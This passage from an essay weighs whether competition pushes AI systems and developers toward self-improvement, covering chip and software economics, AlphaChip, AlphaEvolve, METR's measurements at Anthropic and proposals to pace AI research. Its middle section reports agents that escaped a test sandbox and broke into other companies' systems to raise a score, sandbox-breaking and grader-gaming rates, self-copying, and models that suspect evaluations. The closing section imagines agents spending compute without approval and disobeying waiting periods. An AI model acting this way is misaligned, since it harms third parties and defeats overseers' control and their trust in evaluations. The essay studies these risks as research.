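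If 20 rivals copy the discovery at once, they gain 40 units between them, while the company that paid 10 units for it gains 2 and ends up 8 worse off. If that company keeps the discovery private for ten periods, it gains 20 and makes a profit of 10. It has to keep the discovery private for five periods to break even.

When competitors are rewarded only for their relative performance, paying for an improvement that everyone shares gains the payer nothing. Suppose a cloud provider divides its servers among 21 freight schedulers in proportion to the work each one does. If one scheduler pays for a method that doubles everyone's output, each still gets 4.8 percent of the servers, and the payer has lost what it spent. If the method had doubled only the payer's output, its share would have risen to 9.1 percent.

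A large company can profit even from discoveries it can't keep secret. If a discovery saves 2 units per data centre, a company with 20 data centres saves 40 units in the first period, even if others copy the method. A company with one data centre would do better to wait and copy.

### Software, published research and chips

| | Change to one's own software | Published research result | New chip |
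|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Staff or agent time, and some compute | Many experiments, some of which fail | Often hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Delay before it helps | Days to months | Months, if it has to go into a new model | Usually more than a year |
| Ease of copying | Hard while the code stays private | Easy for anyone with the staff and compute | Hard, since a rival needs its own design and a manufacturer |
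| Who can be excluded | Everyone, until the method leaks | Almost nobody | Everyone, if the owner doesn't sell it |

AlphaChip, a Google system that arranges the large blocks of a chip, belongs mostly in the middle column. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that the company described the method in a 2020 preprint and later released the code, and then a trained model. The chipmaker MediaTek has since extended AlphaChip for its own products. Two of AlphaChip's creators, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, left to found the chip-design company Ricursive, which investors have valued at $4 billion, according to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026).

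However, Google kept most of its own chip designs to itself. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) explain in *That Chip Has Sailed* that AlphaChip gets better and faster after training on earlier designs. On one open-source processor, an untrained version needed 48 hours to approach what a trained version produced in six. A rival that has the code but few designs to train on therefore benefits less. Huxiu also considers data and existing designs the main barrier to entering the industry, because most real designs stay inside chip companies.

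Private software improvements can also benefit others, through lower prices. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes savings in the company's models and in the way it runs them. A day later, OpenAI cut the price of one of these models by 80 percent and another by 20 percent. Customers got at least part of the benefit, even if no rival learned how OpenAI achieved the savings. The lower prices may also have won OpenAI customers, so a company can gain on its rivals without keeping the whole saving.

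### Buying chips and making them

Designing a chip typically takes years and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*. Manufacturing it then requires a factory that takes years to build and depends on specialised machines from other companies. An AI developer that buys chips avoids most of this delay and shares the cost of the design with the other buyers.

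Suppose a new chip costs 300 units to develop and is worth 20 to each of 20 AI developers. No developer would pay for it alone, but a chip company could charge each of them 16, take in 320 and make a profit. If the developers care only about their relative position, none of them gains when they all buy the chip, but each still has to buy it to avoid falling behind the others.

Competition between AI developers can advance hardware even if none of them does chip research, because they fund the chip company's research by buying its chips. This supports part of the argument from competition, but this competition doesn't favour AI systems that invest in developing hardware over those that just buy it.

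A developer that needs enough chips might still design its own. If the design costs $300 million and each chip saves $5,000 compared with buying one, the developer breaks even at 60,000 chips. If AI reduced the design cost to $30 million, the developer would break even at 6,000. Many more companies could then afford their own chips, although having one would no longer be much of an advantage.

OpenAI developed its first chip, Jalapeño, to get more computing capacity, lower costs and depend less on the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). OpenAI also expects better chips to lead to better models, more customers and more revenue to spend on the next generation of infrastructure.

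OpenAI has no plans to offer its Jalapeño chip to others, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), so rivals can't buy it. But they can design their own. Google, Amazon and Microsoft already have their own chips, and Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it wanted to start designing them. Jalapeño is only for running models, so OpenAI still needs chips from Nvidia and others for training.

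TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* says that OpenAI developed the chip with Broadcom, a semiconductor company, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces it. OpenAI can keep its design private, but it cannot keep improvements in TSMC's manufacturing from TSMC's other customers. Bostrom's singleton would not have this problem because it would have no rivals to benefit from the technology it perfects.

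The chip has also been slow to reach customers. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) say that design work began in mid-2024 and that about 16 months passed between hiring the first staff and tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory. OpenAI was testing the chip in June 2026 and planned to use it for customers later that year. A developer that expected to lose its servers within a year would have had no reason to start designing one.

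### Three feedback loops

If AI systems do the research themselves, an improvement can also pay off by making the next one easier. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three loops of this kind:

- In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and the tools around a model, which produces AI that is better at this work.
- In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Better chips make it possible to run more or better AI researchers.
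- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run chip factories, from mining the raw materials onwards. More chips then help to produce more and better robots.

They give rough estimates for each loop once AI has fully automated the work. "Effective compute" counts better software as extra computing power.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
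|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a model | 50% | A trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to produce a stock of new chips | 65% | A million-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | 80% | 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

These are the chances for each loop by itself, ignoring obstacles such as regulation. The estimate is 75 percent for software and chip technology together, and 90 percent for all three loops.

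Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, because AI companies can record their own researchers at work and test a new program quickly. Much knowledge of chipmaking passes from one specialist to another in companies that don't develop AI, and testing a manufacturing method requires physical experiments. Davidson and colleagues also expect anyone who wants fast progress to start with the improvements that take the least time, and to turn to hardware as the software gains run out.

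The loops also differ in who would benefit. If software alone were enough for very rapid progress, the owners of the best algorithms and the most chips, perhaps even a single company, could pull far ahead. If progress also required better chips, suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have some control over it. If it required more factories, control would also be spread across the mining, construction and energy industries. The software loop is both the fastest and the easiest for a competitor to keep to itself, so competition gives AI developers a stronger reason to improve their software than their hardware, at least until software improvements become hard to find.

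### When research speeds itself up

Each improvement tends to be harder to find than the one before. Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a given area of chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity in the chip industry fell by about 6.8 percent a year, according to The Register's report on an earlier version of the paper, *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017).

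This isn't evidence against accelerating progress. At 6.8 percent a year, an 18-fold fall takes a little over 40 years. If density doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times in that period, while the number of researchers doubled about four times. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with about five doublings of density. Davidson and colleagues also get about five, using computing power per dollar.

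Whether progress accelerates depends on how many times output doubles when total research doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so a program that is twice as efficient allows twice as many AI researchers to run. Each doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the last if doubling total research more than doubles efficiency, and more time if it less than doubles efficiency. Human research lacked this feedback loop because better chips didn't produce more engineers.

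A return of five would be far above the threshold of one, but that is the return on laboratories and equipment as well as on researchers' thinking. AI could multiply the thinking much more easily than the other two. Davidson and colleagues expect the return on thinking alone to be lower, though probably still above one.

For software, the estimates are closer to the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several estimates and adds a new one. The table shows what four of them would mean if the first doubling of efficiency took a year and twice as many AI researchers always did twice as much research.

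| Return to research | Basis of the estimate | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | Computer chess | 43 months | 20.6 years |
| 1.07 | Tadepalli's estimate for AI models | 8 months | 8.2 years |
| 1.2 | Computer vision | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 1.89 | Language models | 0.6 months | 3.5 years |

Tadepalli gets 1.07 by dividing the growth in efficiency (0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale) by the growth in research staff (0.86). The plausible range is 0.45 to 2.52, so the data fit both a slowdown and rapid acceleration.

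In Tadepalli's model, efficiency alone is not enough. AI also has to take over new kinds of research task quickly, because otherwise the tasks that only people can do slow progress down. Taking over more tasks without becoming more efficient doesn't work either, since it spreads the same computing power more thinly. The estimated return for taking over new tasks is 3.45, well above the threshold of one.

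Both requirements hold in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. That figure depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose for the inputs, so it isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model also leaves out the possibility that research runs short of computing power for experiments. In the model, better data on efficiency would remove about 45 percent of the uncertainty, more than data on all the other inputs together.

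A feedback loop that starts to accelerate will eventually run into limits. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* cites Davidson's March 2025 estimate that AI would most likely make three years of progress in one year, and possibly ten years' worth.

When progress accelerates, a company also gains more from research that its rivals can copy. Suppose rivals copy every discovery after six months. If efficiency doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as efficient as they are. If it doubles every three months, the leader is four times as efficient. The faster a company expects efficiency to improve, the more reason it has to pay for research rather than wait and copy its rivals.

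### What AI has done for hardware

AlphaChip decides where to put a chip's large blocks, such as its memory, a problem called macro placement. It places them one at a time and learns from a score based on the length of the wiring and how crowded the layout is. In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that AlphaChip took less than six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of human experts.

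Goldie and colleagues say that Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of its AI chips, the Tensor Processing Units, then 15 in another and 25 in a third. In an internal test on 20 blocks, engineers compared layouts without knowing where they came from. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program 13 to 4, with three ties, and another 15 to 1, with four ties.

Outside researchers got worse results with AlphaChip, and a group led by Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng found that older methods did better. Goldie and colleagues objected that the group hadn't trained AlphaChip on other designs first, had used a twentieth as many processes to collect training data, had stopped training too early and had tested the system on outdated kinds of chip.

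Cheng, Kahng and colleagues later revised their study to answer these objections in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). They used Google's own trained version of AlphaChip, nearly ten times as many data-collecting processes as before, twice the recommended amount of training and more modern designs. AlphaChip still did worse than human experts and simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. Both also needed far less computing power. *DiversePlace* (2026), a newer placement paper, describes AlphaChip and its early successors as slow and often weak at following layout rules or handling large designs.

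Google's use of the layouts is good evidence that they were fit for production, because a bad layout in a TPU would be very expensive. It is weaker evidence that AlphaChip was better than the alternatives, since the comparisons in which AlphaChip did better use Google's private designs, and the older methods did better in the public comparisons. AlphaChip is therefore a poor example of AI giving its owner better chips than rivals could get by other means.

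AlphaEvolve provides clearer evidence. In this system, language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports four improvements to Google's own computing:

- A better rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide.
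- A faster way of multiplying large matrices sped up one routine used to train Gemini, Google's main AI model, by 23 percent and cut the total training time by 1 percent.
- Another routine, which many language models use, ran up to 32.5 percent faster.
- Removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit made it simpler, and Google put the new version into a forthcoming TPU.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so the faster training is a small example of recursive self-improvement. The scheduling rule is worth more to a larger owner. A 0.7 percent saving is worth 7,000 processors to a company with a million, but only 70 to a company with 10,000, which might not cover the cost of the search.

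By May 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). Google had also used it to find better rules for managing a cache, a chip's fast temporary memory, in two days instead of months. But other companies were benefiting too. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, and the chip manufacturer Substrate used it to make its simulations several times faster. Nawalgaria, a product manager at Google, announced that the system had gone on general sale in July. Selling it lets Google earn money from its customers' improvements, but Google gives up some of the advantage of being the only company with the tool.

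AI now does a much larger share of chip design. OpenAI used AI to test possible designs for its first chip, Jalapeño, shorten the checking and improve the arithmetic circuits. The chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Shan and colleagues tested it in OpenAI's laboratories and judged it industry-leading, which is unusual for a first chip.

In August 2026, the startup Architect Labs announced Redwood, an AI chip that its AI system designed and checked in less than two weeks. Two people wrote the specification. Redwood runs AI models on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture, so the company could test the design without waiting for a factory.

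In November, AI agents designed a new kind of processor called Frostbite. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that in tests before manufacture it did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple conventional processor. According to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026), people chose the 25 test programs and let the agents tune the design on ten of them. On the other 15, Frostbite did 3.83 times as much work per watt, so most of its advantage didn't depend on tuning. Neither figure compares Frostbite with the best chip a competitor could buy.

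All these systems worked on problems that people set. They show that AI can do much of the work of improving hardware, which makes that work cheaper for whoever pays for it, but not that an AI system would choose to do it in order to compete.

Manufacturing delays also remain when chip design gets faster. Huxiu reports that AI is reducing the usual 18-to-24-month design cycle to less than a year. If AI cut an 18-month design to two months, but making, testing and installing the chips still took a year, the total wait would fall from 30 months to 14. As design gets faster, more of the advantage would go to companies that can get manufacturing capacity, whether or not they have the best AI for designing chips.

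### Data on who benefits

Most companies publish what an improvement does for them but not how long they have it to themselves. Researchers could record when a developer first reaches a given level of performance at a given cost, and how many months its rivals take to match it. They could then compare those times for methods the developer published and methods it kept private. If rivals caught up equally fast in both cases, secrecy would do little to protect whoever paid for the research.

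To tell who benefits from an improvement, researchers would need data on costs as well as prices. Suppose an improvement cuts the cost of a task from 10 cents to 4. If the price falls from 15 cents to 9, customers get the whole saving. If it falls only to 13, the developer keeps 4 of the 6 cents saved. Even in the first case, the developer might gain by attracting customers from its rivals, so researchers should look at market share too.

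For chips, the best comparison is between a developer's own chip and the best one on sale, including design costs. Suppose a developer's chip does a third more work per dollar when it enters service, but a chip that anyone can buy matches it nine months later. The developer then has nine months to recover its design costs. If that were usually too short, competition would favour developers that buy their chips.

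Tadepalli's proposal to measure efficiency at the leading companies would also help, if each company published its own figures. An industry-wide average could show whether research was speeding up, but not whether the companies that paid for it were gaining on the others.

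## What AI systems and their developers do now

AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors, but only because companies tell them to. If the argument from competition is right, some systems would also seek ability or resources without instructions, and competition would force developers who wanted to slow down to keep going.

### What models do without instructions

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) compares two kinds of language model. Developers train one kind by rewarding success at a task, as OpenAI did with o1, and the other by rewarding answers that people prefer. The researchers expected the first kind to be more prone to pursuing instrumental goals, and built a benchmark called InstrumentalEval to test this. In early experiments, a model given the task of making money unexpectedly tried to copy itself.

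The model was seeking more copies of itself rather than greater intelligence. This fits Omohundro's reasoning, because more copies could earn more money. It also fits Boudry's view that a model in a scenario about an ambitious AI simply continues the story.

An incident in July 2026 is harder to explain as storytelling. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on its agents in a locked environment. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents got out onto the internet and broke into the systems of at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise their score on the test. Access to other people's computers had become an instrumental goal, but nothing in the account suggests that the agents tried to make themselves more capable.

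Developers now test for this kind of behaviour. Anthropic put its model Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5. Google tried to tempt its Gemini 4 Argon model into sabotaging safety monitoring. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) reports that the model didn't do so, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

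The fall from 39 percent to about 3 percent suggests that developers can select against unwanted behaviour, as Boudry argues, provided models behave the same way when they don't suspect a test. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release version, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

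Suppose a model suspects a test in 96 runs out of 100 and behaves well in all of them, but takes forbidden resources in three of the other four. The evaluators would record a rate of 3 percent, while the rate in ordinary use could be as high as 75 percent. They could separately analyze the runs in which the model suspects nothing, but they would need 10,000 runs to get 400 like that, and a model can suspect a test without saying so. A low rate is therefore weak evidence when the model nearly always suspects a test, though this does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves worse outside tests.

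These tests also don't measure the behaviour the argument is about. A direct test would give an agent a long task, a budget and permission to spend some of the budget on improving its own tools. Suppose two hours spent improving its tools would make the agent 1.5 times as fast. By the earlier arithmetic, the agent would get more done by making the improvement if it had more than six hours in total. If agents with ten hours made the improvement and agents with four hours didn't, they would be weighing self-improvement as an instrumental goal. Evaluators could then add a rival competing for the same budget and see whether the agents spent more of it on improving their tools.

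### Research that developers ask for

There is much better evidence about research that AI systems do when instructed. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, sent a small team to Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on model performance, training compute and staffing. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports the team's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

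Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This main estimate uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, it gets only 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

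*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the rate of progress requires a much larger increase in how fast researchers work. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.) A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add up. If compute keeps growing at the old rate and better algorithms used to supply half of the growth, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If they used to supply two thirds, the figure is 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

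Finding better algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. If the two are equally important and the supply of experimental computing stays on its old path, doubling the speed of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so the boost from AI has to keep growing to sustain the new pace. Cotra roughly guesses that researchers now get ten times as much done. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve times.

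Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean they do eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone had still more than doubled a researcher's effective output by the second quarter of 2026, assuming the new code is as good and concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

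Anthropic says it has not yet reached full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without help.

### Why the companies' accounts differ

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate and that it saw no significant speed-up from AI. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company attributed the above-trend score of Gemini 4 Argon to more compute and organisational investment. However, in an interview published by The News International on 29 November, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement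 a major factor in its recent gains.

Both statements could be true. Suppose a laboratory's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index. New ideas have become harder to find, so people working without AI would now achieve only 7, and AI contributes the other 3. Progress on the index has not accelerated, but AI is responsible for 30 percent of it. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking some weeks after the report, and AI may have been doing more of the work by then.

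The apparent acceleration also depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by one sudden jump, at Claude Mythos, with no other change in the rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear only with the unreleased models that the company uses internally. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected less, forecasting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

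Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that the company had already crossed the threshold.

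In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same document, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

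There is good evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, weaker evidence about how much, and little public evidence that the same is happening everywhere. Outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Where the pressure acts

Anthropic told METR that it was removing that evidence because it contained confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This suggests that Anthropic expected rivals to gain from its methods. The competition behind today's self-improvement is between companies, and the knowledge they guard is the kind that spreads most easily to rivals.

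This competition still selects among AI systems. A company that wants faster research gives its computing power to whichever model does research best, sometimes long before customers see it. This can happen even if the model has no goal of its own. The company may retire the model once it has helped to build a successor.

A company with better research models still needs hardware. Under Cotra's simple assumptions, a company with equally productive researchers but half its rival's computing power for experiments would find better algorithms about 71 percent as fast. The more research AI can do, the more a company gains from having enough chips to test the results, so developers have a reason to buy or design more chips.

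Hammond and colleagues write that selection pressures on AI agents come from training and from the choices of the people who deploy and use them. Training is currently the stronger pressure, because it determines what a system is like before it has any users. Developers control it directly. Pressure after deployment is more diffuse, since thousands of customers choose agents for their own reasons, but it may grow as agents adapt while in use and interact more with one another. Large groups of interacting advanced agents are still rare, and the existing ones often work under tight control, as in automated warehouses.

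Hammond and colleagues warn that competition could favour undesirable dispositions and capabilities. Developers mostly test their systems one at a time, so they could miss traits that give an advantage only against other agents. Hammond and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents against varied opponents and simulating the pressures the agents will face in use.

### Whether companies can slow down

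In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI backed the letter. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company said it expected that progress might one day become so fast that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement."

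The signatories describe strong pressure that still leaves some choice, and companies have since slowed down in small ways. After the July break-ins, OpenAI paused its own model training, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve its models more slowly. In November he announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and was not prompted by any incident.

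Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, it would be giving up nearly half of it. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the delay sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and thinks this figure is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so the company can start training later with better methods.

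The delay is therefore a weak test of the claim that competition leaves no choice. It shows that Anthropic could postpone a training run without a rule that bound its rivals, but not that the company could withstand falling behind in research.

Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training a new model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future capabilities. Amodei wants the law to require every leading company to observe a similar wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, separately ran the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such a wait would delay superintelligence. The table combines their results with Lifland's medians.

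| Wait before each new model helps with research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The waits delay later milestones more because they add up across successive AI models. The total delay stays modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind. These estimates come from one forecasting model, have wide uncertainty, and assume that companies keep to the wait throughout.

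Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait for each generation of Claude hopelessly short. Even if recursive self-improvement took six more generations to reach its most dangerous stage, the waits would add up to only 84 days. Häggström wants companies to stop altogether. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to stopping partly on competitive grounds, arguing that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

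Amodei also thinks competition can encourage caution. When somebody joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few recruits have done so, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and admits that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the strategy encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. A company in second place could adopt the same practices and add less to the pressure.

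A law would change the incentives more than one company's example, because the companies it covered could slow down without losing ground to one another. Amodei's proposal also includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block dangerous training. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain.

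Sacks's charge has some force against the assessments and audits, since large companies can bear their fixed costs more easily than small ones. It applies less well to the waiting period. As Amodei describes it, the wait covers models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would mainly slow the leading companies and help others catch up. He also opposes letting companies escape liability by complying with the new rules, and wants states to remain free to set stricter ones. But if the leading companies wrote the details of the rules, they could still use them to gain an advantage over competitors.

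A national law would also leave competition between countries in place. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than that lead, and so would probably require an international agreement.

### Signs that systems have become the competitors

The events of 2026 still fit a contest between companies. People at OpenAI and Anthropic decided to interrupt or postpone training, and the systems did not carry on without them. Several observations would show that this was changing:

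- Agents spend computing power on improving themselves without approval, and spend more when a rival threatens their supply.
- Agents pay for their own servers out of what they earn, so that the most profitable versions multiply without anybody choosing them.
- Versions that a developer has withdrawn keep running and producing successors.
- AI systems decide which models to train next, by standards that people neither set nor review.

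The last of these could happen gradually inside an ordinary company. Managers might let agents choose between research models because the agents choose better, then stop checking the choices because checking takes too long. The company would still own the systems and compete for customers, but the agents would select the models. Researchers could look for this by asking who decided to train, copy or retire each model, and how often a person overruled an AI system's recommendation.

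Outside evaluators could also use waiting periods to check whether the pressure comes from competition between companies or between AI systems. During Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, they could record which models work on capabilities research and where their computing power comes from. If agents found ways to use the new model despite the waiting period, evaluators would need to find out whether employees had quietly allowed it. Employees who did so would be responding to competition between companies. If the agents had disobeyed instructions in order to protect their own share of the computing power, that would be evidence of competition between the systems.
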